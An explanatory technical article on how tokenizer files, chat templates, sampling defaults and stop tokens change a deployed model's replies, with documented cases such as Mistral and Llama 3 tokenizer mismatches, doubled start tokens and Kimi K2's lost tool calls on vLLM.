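# How tokenizer files, sampling settings and stopping rules change what a deployed language model says

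## From prompt to visible answer: the settings around a language model

A large language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number. Its only output is a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software formats the conversation, uses those probabilities to pick tokens, ends the reply and turns the tokens back into text on a screen. The software and hardware that do this are called the serving stack, and a model that runs on one for people to use is a deployed model.

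Most of these steps have settings. Some ship with the model in small files beside the weights. The server's operator chooses others, and a few arrive with each request. Changing any of them can change the reply, even though the weights stay the same.

### One question through the pipeline

gpt-oss is a family of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to run. Suppose an application sends one of them the question "What is 2 + 2?"

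The application sends the question in a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are system (instructions on how the model should act), user (the person) and assistant (the model's earlier replies). Here the list holds a single user message. A chat template, a small program that ships with the model, turns the list into one continuous text in the layout used in the model's training.

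For gpt-oss, that layout is a marker that opens a message, the word "user", another marker, the question, and a marker that closes the message. The template then opens a message with the role "assistant" and leaves it unfinished. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers software library, stresses that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. Without the opened assistant message, the model may go on writing the user's message.

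The markers are special tokens, which signal structure rather than represent ordinary text. OpenAI lists them with their numbers, or token IDs: 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the role from the content, and 200007 closes the message. The tokenizer, a program with its own data files, converts the rest of the text to IDs too, so the model receives only integers. "What" becomes 4827, and " is", with its leading space, becomes 382. A lone space is 220, "2" is 17 and " +" is 659.

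The model runs its computation over the whole sequence and produces a raw score, or logit, for each entry in its vocabulary, which here has more than 200,000 entries. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Imagine that only three tokens were in the running after "2 + 2 = ", with invented logits of 9 for "4", 5 for "5" and 3 for "3". The exponentials are about 8,103, 148 and 20, and the probabilities come to 98.0, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent. (Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, rescales the logits just before this step.)

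Something now has to choose a token, and the procedure for choosing is decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in line with the probabilities, usually after discarding some of the unlikely ones. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, and this loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, write the whole process as three operations: encode the prompt into tokens t_1 to t_k, sample a continuation t_(k+1) to t_n, and decode the continuation into text. The probability of a given continuation is a product with one factor for each turn of the loop:

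P(t_(k+1), …, t_n | t_1, …, t_k) = ∏ P(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)), for i from k+1 to n

A Chinese translation of OpenAI's format guide, *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, lists the 36 token IDs in a complete reply to this question. Eighteen encode a short piece of reasoning, which repeats the question and describes it as simple arithmetic. Ten mark structure or name the parts of the reply. The other eight (17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13) encode the visible answer, "2 + 2 = 4." The last ID in the list is 200002, an end token, and the software stops generating when it appears.

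The server then removes the markers, separates the reasoning from the answer and converts the eight remaining tokens back into text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells deployers not to show the raw reasoning to end users, because it can contain harmful material or reveal the deployer's instructions. The application receives the answer and a few other fields. One of these, the finish reason, records why generation ended, such as an end token, a length limit or a call to an outside tool.

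This last stage can fail independently of the others. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported that gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, returned text containing the end marker, and that the reasoning field was missing. It is normal for the model to generate this marker, but a later step should have removed it.

### How text becomes tokens

A token ID has meaning only within the tokenizer that assigned it. Virtually all current large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a tokenizer's vocabulary by counting pairs, according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026).

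Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in the company's online course, works through a corpus of five words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. BPE repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new token. The most frequent pair at first is "u" followed by "g", which occurs 20 times, so the first merge rule creates "ug". After the counts are updated, "u" and "n" lead with 16 and become "un". Next, "h" and "ug" lead with 15 and become "hug". Training continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose in advance.

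The toy tokenizer numbers its ten tokens from 0 in the order they joined the vocabulary. To encode a word, it splits the word into letters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s", which are tokens 9 and 5. "bug" never occurred in the corpus, but the tokenizer can still encode it as "b" and "ug", tokens 0 and 7. The order of the rules matters because if a rule joining "h" and "u" were at the top of the list, "hug" would become "hu" and "g", and a model would receive different numbers for the same word.

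The toy tokenizer cannot write "thug" because it has no "t". Many real tokenizers avoid this gap by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of computer storage, instead of from letters, since any text is a string of bytes. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special token. Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 come from BPE, and Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives a rule of thumb that a token covers three to four characters of English but only 1.5 to 1.8 of Chinese.

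Before any merging happens, a pattern-matching rule cuts the text into chunks that roughly match words, numbers, punctuation marks and stretches of whitespace. This step is called pretokenization, and no token may cross the boundary between two chunks. A space normally belongs to the word after it. In an example from Schmidt and colleagues, a sentence that ends in "can be hard." yields the chunks " can", " be", " hard" and ".". Under this rule, "can be" can never become a single token, however often it appears in the training text. After BPE training, 75 to 90 per cent of chunks are single tokens, and those split into several tokens are mainly rarer words.

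The boundary rule has exceptions. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a token in those languages may span several words. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) built an English tokenizer that drops the rule partway through its training and so learns whole phrases. It encodes "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." in 7 tokens, where ordinary BPE needs 13. When they trained two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the tokenizer, the one with phrase tokens scored 4.0 percentage points higher on average over 30 tasks. A deployer cannot swap in a better tokenizer after training, because the model's weights were trained to work with particular token IDs.

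Splitting and merging are the second and third of the five stages that Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) lists. First, a normaliser tidies the text, for example by lowercasing it. The pre-tokenizer then splits the text, and BPE or another algorithm turns the pieces into token IDs. A post-processor adds special tokens, and a decoder converts IDs back to text. In the article's example, "hello world" is 9906, 1917 after the third stage and 1, 9906, 1917, 2 after the fourth, which adds a start token and an end token. Each stage is independent, so editing just one can change what the model receives.

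### What the weights determine

The weights fix the probability of the next token given the previous tokens. Every other step can change while the weights stay the same.

The probability of the next token depends on the previous tokens, not just the text they spell. Several token sequences can spell the same string. For example, a model with the toy vocabulary could generate "h", "ug", "s" where its tokenizer would encode the same string as "hug", "s", and the probabilities for what follows may differ. Real systems run into this when they convert a reply to text and later encode it again. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, describes how the new token IDs can differ from the original ones even though the text is identical.

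vLLM can return the log probabilities of tokens along with the reply. A launch option determines whether these are raw values, as the model produced them, or processed values, calculated after temperature and the other sampling rules have been applied. The default is raw, so the probability a developer sees for a token may be quite different from the one the sampler used.

A small difference at one step can affect all the later ones, because the model chooses each token based on the tokens before it. Suppose that each token in a 36-token reply had a probability of 98 per cent. The product formula then gives that exact reply a probability of about 48 per cent, so roughly half of all sampled runs would depart from it at some point and continue from a different text.

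The claim about the weights assumes that the server loads the same numbers and runs the same computation with them, which it may not. By default, vLLM loads a model with 32-bit weights at 16-bit precision, and deployers often go further and quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. Both can change the probabilities themselves.

### Where the settings live

Six places hold the settings that matter for a reply.

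| Place | Usual form | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer files | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | How text splits into tokens, which ID each token has, which tokens are special, and how IDs turn back into text |
| Chat template | A short program, in the tokenizer configuration or a file of its own | How a list of messages becomes one text |
| Model config | `config.json` | The structure of the network, including its vocabulary size and context length, and the number format of the weights |
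| Generation config | `generation_config.json` | The default sampling settings and end tokens |
| Launch options | Arguments to the command that starts the server | Which of the files above the server uses, what overrides them, and how it separates reasoning and tool calls from the answer |
| Individual request | Fields sent along with the messages | Sampling, stop sequences and length limits for one reply |

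The same setting, such as temperature, can have a value in three of these places. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* explains that the server takes its defaults from the model's generation config if there is one. Whoever starts the server can override single values in that file or ignore the file, in which case vLLM's own defaults apply. A request that sets a temperature overrides the default for that reply only. SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* describes a similar arrangement in another serving program, where defaults normally come from the model's file unless a launch option turns this off. Two servers with identical weights can therefore treat the same request differently if it doesn't set a temperature.

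Requests do not always have the last word. By default vLLM uses the chat template that the operator or the tokenizer supplies, whatever template a request may contain. If the generation config has a maximum number of new tokens, that becomes a limit for every request to the server. Options for the template work the other way round: an operator can turn off a model's reasoning mode by default, and a request can turn it on again. (Which source of end tokens prevails is a more tangled matter.)

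A request can also change more than the familiar sampling settings. With vLLM, a caller can restrict the reply to a list of permitted token IDs, make the server ignore the end token, or cap the number of reasoning tokens. The caller can also cut the prompt to a given length from either end, so that the model receives only part of what the application sent.

A wrong setting often produces no error message. For example, vLLM has a launch option that selects between two prompt formats for Cohere's models, and its documentation warns that the wrong choice produces, without an error, a prompt the model was not trained on. The model usually still writes text but leaves out citations, tool calls or reasoning. Someone who tested the server with a few casual questions could easily miss the problem.

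People can inspect the intermediate steps if they run their own server or use one that exposes them. On request, vLLM returns the exact text the chat template produced and the token IDs of the prompt and reply. Comparing those IDs with the ones the model's original tokenizer gives for the same text shows directly whether the server has loaded the right tokenizer files.

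## Loading the right tokenizer files

A server loads its tokenizer from files stored beside the weights, and people copy, convert and repack those files far more often than they retrain the model. Six things must match those used in training: the vocabulary, the merge list, the pretokenization pattern, the normalisation rules, the tokens that developers added by hand, and the flags that add start or end tokens to the text. A mismatch in any of them can change the token IDs. The harm ranges from making the input unusable to barely changing the model's behaviour.

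### Vocabulary and merge list

Suppose someone loaded the toy tokenizer's vocabulary with its ten tokens in alphabetical order. "hugs" would be encoded as 3 and 6 instead of 9 and 5, and the model learned 3 and 6 as "n" and "u". The reply would also be garbled, because the IDs the model generated would be decoded into the wrong pieces of text, which makes this kind of fault hard to miss.

A missing vocabulary can be harder to notice. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical model that sorts text into classes. When its tokenizer file went missing, the loading software raised no error and supplied a vocabulary of five tokens. The model could not read its input, so it gave the answer it defaults to when it has no information. Its probabilities still looked well formed, and the same input always gave the same output. The study recommends checking the size of the vocabulary at start-up, and how much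 of a fixed test string comes out as unknown tokens. People would probably notice this fault sooner in a chat model, because its replies would have nothing to do with their questions.

A wrong merge list does less damage, since the tokens still spell the user's text and only the splits between them change. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, deliberately corrupted the merge list of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model, and used the corrupted list to encode prompts. They tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, on translation (with COMET, an automatic quality score) and on open-ended writing (with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones).

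| Encoding of the prompts | MMLU | Czech to English (COMET) | Open-ended writing (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original merge list | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| Merges in random order | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| 149,802 merges deleted | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.170 |
| Single characters | 0.624 | 0.520 | 0.399 |

Someone who tested such a server only with multiple-choice questions would see a loss of three or four points, even though its longer texts had gone badly wrong.

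Milder damage had much less effect, and performance stayed fairly stable even after 107,060 merges were deleted. Sawada and Goyal also tried replacing the merge list with a rule that works from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits. This barely changed the scores. They suggest that the model relies mainly on tokens it saw often in training, and that only severe corruption removes those tokens.

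### Reading text in unusual pieces

The best argument that a wrong split need not matter much comes from *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study tested three instruction-tuned models, which are models further trained to follow instructions and answer questions. Each model received text split into randomly chosen smaller tokens instead of the usual ones, so that " cat" might arrive as a space, "c" and "at". Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 per cent. When the text was split into single characters, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent respectively.

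Results varied widely around these averages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 1.8 points and OLMo's by 37.4. A few tasks became easier. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised Llama's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

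Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did far worse. When they received a question as single characters, they produced text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". Zheng and colleagues ran two small tests on Llama to find out why. Both the base and the instruction-tuned version could repeat an unusually split word correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, but neither could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling. Both seem to recognise the words but treat them as badly spelled. A base model then continues in the same style, whereas a chat model writes its answer as a separate turn. When the researchers removed this separation by fine-tuning a small model without a chat template between question and answer, the share of its output made up of common English words fell from 0.786 to 0.070.

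This may also explain why open-ended writing suffered so badly in Sawada and Goyal's experiment. Their prompts were the opening sentences of scientific papers, and the model had to carry on from the oddly split text. A strong chat model that answers questions can probably tolerate a good deal of this, but a base model or a text-completion service is at much greater risk. (A prompt that ends inside a token is a separate problem, because there the model has to generate an unusual split and not just read one.)

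### Pretokenization patterns and normalisation

Several of the best-documented tokenizer faults lie in the pretokenization pattern, which any program that converts or reimplements a tokenizer has to reproduce exactly.

Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* concerns Mistral Small 3.1, whose tokenizer file for the Transformers library contained the wrong pattern for splitting text. The company's own library encodes "The" in single quotation marks as 1, 1039, 1784, 1039 (a start token, a quotation mark, "The" and another quotation mark). Transformers gave 1, 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039, with "T" and "he" as separate tokens. The faulty pattern had a rule for English contractions, such as the "'t" in "don't". The rule ignored case, so it also matched "'T" and split the text after it.

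Mistral AI found a discrepancy in less than 1 per cent of tokens, which should do a chat model little harm, going by the results of Zheng and colleagues. The company was concerned that people who had fine-tuned the model with the faulty file might get worse results and need longer training. Setting `fix_mistral_regex=True` when loading the tokenizer corrects the problem. Version 4.57.2 of Transformers also fixed a problem with some Mistral tokenizers, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.2*.

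Transformers prints a warning when a tokenizer appears to have the faulty pattern, but it has given false alarms. One user complained of seeing the warning thousands of times while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer, and the library's developers later made the check skip models from companies other than Mistral. Encoding the quoted "The" is a quick way to check whether a Mistral model's tokenizer has the fault.

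There is a larger gap in *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a discussion of Mistral-Nemo, where one user encoded the string ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" with both versions of the tokenizer that Transformers then offered. The fast version gave four tokens, one for each word and the full stop before it. The slow version used an old pattern and gave eleven. The text of the prompt would have looked the same in both cases.

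An earlier case involved llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers and uses its own file format. Many early conversions of Llama 3 did not record which pattern the model needed. *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (ggerganov, 2024) added the right patterns and a field in the file to identify them. Older files now trigger a warning, which smcleod quoted in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*: "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" Converting the model again fixed the problem.

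It is less clear how much quality those files had lost. The user who started *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?* had a Llama 3 file that gave 3333 + 777 as 11110, and suspected the pattern was the cause. With the proper chat template, an older file that still triggered the warning gave the correct answer, 4110. The two files were compressed to different degrees, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the template was at least part of the problem.

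Normalisation comes before the pattern and can go wrong in the same way. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has two ways to write the same text. The Japanese character "が" can be a single character or "か" followed by a voicing mark, and both look identical on screen. If the training tokenizer combined "か" and the mark into one character and the deployed one doesn't, the model receives different IDs, which English test prompts would not reveal. In *Swift Transformers matches Hugging Face tokenizers byte-for-byte*, Cuenca (2026) announced a release that made a second implementation match the reference one on Korean syllables, Japanese voicing marks and emoji.

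Lowercasing raises the same issue. In *KinyaMed*, changing only the capitalisation could alter the model's answer for a third of inputs, although the study could not separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the training text. A variation that the tokenizer normalised away had no effect because the model received the same token IDs.

### Start and end tokens

Many models expect a start token, also called the beginning-of-sequence or BOS token, at the front of every input. Take the "Hello world" example from Hugging Face again, with 1 as the start token and 2 as the end token. For a model that expects a start token and no end token in its prompt, the possibilities are:

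| Encoding | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 9906, 1917 |
| Start token missing | 9906, 1917 |
| Start token doubled | 1, 1, 9906, 1917 |
| Unwanted end token | 1, 9906, 1917, 2 |

All four turn back into "Hello world" if the software hides special tokens, so a log of the text alone cannot tell them apart.

An unwanted end token marks the text as finished before the model begins its reply. The likely symptoms are an empty reply or one that ignores the prompt and starts on something else.

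Start tokens are usually doubled because the chat template writes one into the text and the tokenizer then adds another in front. Hugging Face warns that this hurts performance and advises either letting the template function produce the token IDs directly or setting `add_special_tokens=False` when encoding the finished text. llama.cpp prints a warning when a prompt starts with two start tokens, as a Llama 3 user reported in *about bos token*. llama.cpp has also caused the doubling itself, because its routine for removing duplicates could fail to run when the input settings disagreed with the template. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* fixed this by making the routine follow the template's values.

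A second start token shifts every later token by one position, which can be enough to change a reply even under greedy decoding. One developer exactly reproduced a faulty server's altered output by adding the extra token by hand to a Llama 3.1 prompt in Transformers. The altered reply isn't necessarily bad. The Llama 3 prompt that produced the correct sum of 4110 also began with two start tokens.

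Fine-tuning can train the fault into a model. In a talk for AI Engineer (2024), Daniel Han of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, pointed out that a model can train successfully on examples with two start tokens and then receive input in a different format when it is used.

A missing start token seems to be the more serious fault, at least for Google's Gemma models. In *add_special_tokens=False results in poor generation*, DMaksimov ran the example from a Gemma 7B model card and got unsatisfactory text. The results improved markedly once the tokenizer added the start token. Hugging Face advises the opposite because it assumes that the template has already supplied the token, so the only safe course is to check the first few token IDs.

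Part of the reason is that a model processes each token by mixing in information from earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. When there is little worth mixing in, the model can put most of the weight on the first token, where it does no harm. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models always trained with a start token first come to depend on it for this purpose and perform much worse without it. Other models use whichever token comes first.

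No evidence suggests that a model needs a start token in principle. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports little difference between models trained with and without one. After the longer of two training runs, they scored 59.1 and 59.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The study also notes that open models follow no consistent practice, so a deployer can't guess the right setting from another model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the start token plays a significant role in the Gemma family, but how much it matters depends on the model's generation and size.

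Gemma 4 needed a correction of this kind in April 2026. *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) changed llama.cpp's conversion script to switch the start token on, and also dealt with older files. In *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp*, ericxhc posted a loading log that shows llama.cpp overriding the start-token flag in one such file. That user's model still repeated a single unused token endlessly, for reasons that remain unclear.

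### Added tokens and the "special" flag

Developers add some tokens to the vocabulary by hand, outside BPE training. Most mark structure, such as the start of a turn, but some stand for ordinary text. Gemma has tokens for HTML tags and for runs of spaces, and llama.cpp used to split both incorrectly because its conversion script failed to identify all the added tokens. Users had to convert their models again to get the fix. This kind of fault would mainly affect web pages and indented code, so it would go unnoticed in casual conversation.

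Errors in these definitions can come from the model's own developer. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison describes seeing stray end-of-turn markers at the end of replies from Microsoft's Phi-4. A bug in the tokenizer definition that Microsoft had released caused them, and Unsloth published corrected files.

A tokenizer normally searches the text for added tokens before it splits the rest. If a user's message contains the exact characters of a role marker, perhaps in a question about chat templates, the tokenizer may convert them to the marker's own ID. The model then receives the same number that the template would have inserted, so it cannot distinguish the user's text from a real marker. In Willison's (2024) example from Phi-3, an earlier Microsoft model, the marker for an assistant turn becomes the single ID 32001. With the option `split_special_tokens=True`, the same characters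 become six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958.

That option affects only added tokens that the tokenizer files declare special. An added token not declared special keeps its single ID wherever it appears, even if the model learned to treat it as structure. Such undeclared structural tokens are common. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found them in 33 of the 67 distinct tokenizer configurations used by 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

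The flag also affects the reply, because software that hides special tokens removes only those declared special. Developers therefore have a reason to leave some tokens undeclared. A server may need to find the markers around a tool call in the reply text, and declaring those markers special could hide them and break the tool call.

In the Gemma 4 log, llama.cpp also overrode the type of a structural token that lacked the right one, and logged the problem as "probably a bug in the model". Mistral's own library, described in Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, converts the list of messages directly to token IDs, whereas Transformers first writes out the whole conversation as text. Converting directly lets a library insert the structural IDs itself and encode each user's message as ordinary text.

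## Formatting the conversation with a chat template

A server can have the right tokenizer files and still give the model an incorrectly formatted conversation. The chat template has to reproduce the layout of the model's training conversations exactly. It runs on every request, so a mistake or deliberate tampering in the template affects every conversation on the server.

### From a list of messages to one text

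Most templates are written in Jinja, a small language that programmers also use to fill in web pages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints a typical template, which looks for a system message and checks that user and assistant messages alternate. For each message, it then writes an opening marker, the role, a line break and the content, with any spaces trimmed from the ends. The template's last line opens the assistant's turn. This layout derives from ChatML, OpenAI's early attempt at a standard format, but many other layouts exist.

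Hugging Face gives an example with three messages. The user writes "Hello, how are you?", the assistant says it is doing great and offers help, and the user replies "I'd like to show off how chat templating works!" Zephyr-7B's chat template turns these messages into a single string. In that string, each message has a marker for the user or assistant role, followed by a line break, the message text and an end token.

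Mistral-7B-Instruct grew out of the same base model as Zephyr, but its developers chose a different layout:

| Place in the text | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Very beginning | Nothing | Start token |
| Before a user message | Marker for the user role, line break | Marker that opens an instruction |
| After a user message | End token, line break | Marker that closes an instruction |
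| Before an assistant message | Marker for the assistant role, line break | Nothing |
| After an assistant message | End token, line break | End token |

A person could read either version without trouble. According to Hugging Face, though, these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### Opening the assistant's turn

Most templates can add a generation prompt, the tokens that open an assistant message, after the last user message. For Zephyr, these are the assistant marker and a line break. The `add_generation_prompt` option controls whether they are added. Developers turn it off when they prepare training examples, which already contain the replies, but it must be on when a server generates a reply. Some layouts, such as the Mistral one above, don't need a generation prompt because the reply directly follows the marker that closes the instruction.

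As a user pointed out in Hugging Face's *Why is EOS token added at the end of chat template?*, Phi-3's template once added an end token after the conversation only when the option to add the assistant's opening was off. The developers had intended the token for fine-tuning and later removed it. If a server left the option off by mistake, the prompt would have lacked the assistant's opening and also been marked as finished.

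An application can also write the first words of the reply itself, which is called prefilling. In Hugging Face's example, the assistant message already contains the start of some JSON (a common text format for structured data), and the model continues from there. The `continue_final_message` option allows this by removing the end token from the last message. With a reasoning model, if the application prefills the start of the visible answer, the template closes the reasoning block first, so the model can't continue its reasoning there.

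### What a missing template does

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how much the template alone can change a model's replies. Eight instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters were given ten prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Each model answered every prompt ten times with its template and ten times without, and another language model classified the answers. With the template, 53 per cent of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model", and 1 per cent described feelings or experiences. Without it, the figures were 36 and 15 per cent.

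All eight models shifted in the same direction. Asked "What does it feel like to be you?", Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings when the prompt used its chat template, but wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" when it didn't. The base versions of the models gave disclaimers only 12 per cent of the time, so instruction tuning and the template each account for some of the disclaimers.

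Evidence on whether the chat template improves accuracy is mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested models on competition maths problems with the template and a maths instruction, with the template alone, and with neither. Instruction-tuned models did best with both and consistently lost accuracy without the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that when each prompt contained one worked example, the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a lot.

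The worked example may explain the difference, since it gives the model a pattern to continue, as the template partly does. Worked examples are common in research prompts but rare in chat services, where the case for using the template is much stronger. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether the template was used.

### Tools and past tool calls

Many chat models can request calls to external functions, such as a weather lookup. Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives the example of `get_current_temperature`, which takes a place and a unit. The application sends a description of the function with the messages, and the template writes that description into the prompt. It includes the function's name and purpose, and the name, type and meaning of each argument, but the model never receives the function's code.

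When a user asks for the temperature in Paris, the model generates a request that names the function and gives "Paris, France" and "celsius" as its arguments. The application runs the function, since the model can't, and adds two messages to the list: the model's request, with the role "assistant", and the result, "22", with the role "tool". It then sends the whole list back, the template formats it again, and the model generates a reply that gives the temperature as 22°C.

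Tool call layouts vary even more than message layouts. The table draws on Hugging Face's example, Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* and Moonshot AI's *Tool Calling*, a guide to its Kimi K2 model.

| Model | How it writes a tool call, between opening and closing markers |
|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro (Llama 3) | One JSON object with the function's name and arguments |
| Gemma 4 | The word "call", a colon, the function's name and the arguments in braces, with a special marker in place of quotation marks |
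| Kimi K2 | An ID such as `functions.get_weather:0`, a separating marker, then the arguments in JSON |

Applications often send their messages in OpenAI's format whichever model they use, so the template has to handle any differences from the format the model expects. OpenAI's format stores the arguments of a tool call as a string, whereas Transformers needs a structured object. Hugging Face warns that using a string there can cause errors or strange behaviour. The server also affects the prompt. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, it includes the tool descriptions by default, even when the request rules out tool calls.

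### How Kimi K2 lost its tool calls on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 and testing it with about 4,000 requests from a Moonshot AI benchmark. (The benchmark is now part of a wider testing programme, which the company describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.) Moonshot AI's own service had made 1,286 tool calls on this test, and every one was valid, which means that software could read it and that it matched the description of a tool. vLLM produced 218 valid calls, 17 per cent as many.

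Another 30 calls failed validation, but most of the missing calls produced no error. On vLLM, 3,705 requests ended with the finish reason "stop", as an ordinary text answer does, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot AI's service.

To find the cause, the engineer bypassed vLLM's handling of the template. They called the tokenizer's template function directly to produce the full prompt, then sent it to vLLM's completions endpoint, which accepts raw text and applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. The model could make the calls, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

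vLLM built prompts without the generation prompt, so they ended right after the user's message. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function declares. Kimi K2's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` only through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped the option without a warning. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a structured reply. Moonshot AI's Kimi team fixed this by declaring the option in the model's tokenizer configuration. The engineer also submitted a change that lets vLLM pass standard template options through the catch-all.

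A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant message that only calls a tool often has an empty string as its content. vLLM converts this string to a list containing one empty text item, because it uses lists internally for all content. Kimi K2's template could only handle a string, so it printed the list literally as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` in the prompt, just before the old tool call. The fixed template checks whether the content is a string or a list and handles both.

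The remaining fault was in the parser, the part of the server that finds tool calls in the model's output. Kimi K2's call IDs should have the form `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser took the function's name from the part after the full stop. Sometimes the model wrote just `search:2`, which has no full stop to split on, so the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise valid call. The sample parser in Moonshot AI's own guide splits the ID the same way and would also fail.

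The Kimi team traced these short IDs to the conversation history. When earlier calls came from another system and had IDs like `search:0`, the model tended to copy that style. Moonshot AI's service avoids this by renaming all old IDs before the model receives them, and the team recommends that other hosts do the same. Fixing the first two faults also made the bad IDs rarer. According to Moonshot AI, the visible symptom is raw tool-call markers in the reply text, most often after several turns.

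The engineer then ran the benchmark again with the updated template:

| | Moonshot AI's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The post gives two different results for this last run and doesn't explain the difference. Its table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 failures, but its text gives 971 and 316. The table's numbers add up to the stated total of 1,325, while the text's "4.4x improvement" fits 971 valid calls. The two results may come from separate runs. In both, about a quarter of the calls were still invalid.

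The model now called tools at roughly the right moments. It scored 83.57 per cent on a measure that combines the share of its calls that were wanted with the share of wanted calls that it made. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sets a threshold of 80 per cent for this version of the model. A perfect score isn't realistic, because sampling makes results vary between runs of even the same deployment.

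In most of the remaining invalid calls, the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation history. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with its Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit each step to tokens that can still lead to a call to an offered tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The failures were avoidable, since four other hosts scored 100 per cent for valid calls in Moonshot AI's test of 15 November 2025.

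vLLM has since gained constrained decoding for tool calls. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) lists both vLLM and SGLang among the programs that use its software for this. It isn't always on, however. vLLM enforces the format when a request names a particular function or requires some tool call. When the model is free to decide whether to call a tool, vLLM does so only if the request marks at least one tool as strict. A deployer who upgrades the server and changes nothing else could therefore still get the old failures.

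### Checking a template by rendering it by hand

The engineer's method works for any model whose files are available. It needs a request that fails, preferably one with tools and several earlier turns.

1. Run the model's own template function on the messages and tool descriptions, with the generation prompt on, and read the resulting text. The end of the prompt and the old tool calls deserve the closest look.
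2. Send that text to the completions endpoint, and send the original messages to the chat endpoint with the same sampling settings.
3. Compare the two replies. If only the raw text gets a good answer, the server is applying the template wrongly. If the raw reply contains a tool call that is missing from the chat reply, suspect the parser.
4. If the cause is still unclear, compare the token IDs that the model received in each case.

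The engineer didn't need to check the token IDs, but recommends doing so to find subtler faults. Checking them can also reveal a doubled start token, an error in the test itself that occurs if the completions endpoint adds a start token to text that already has one.

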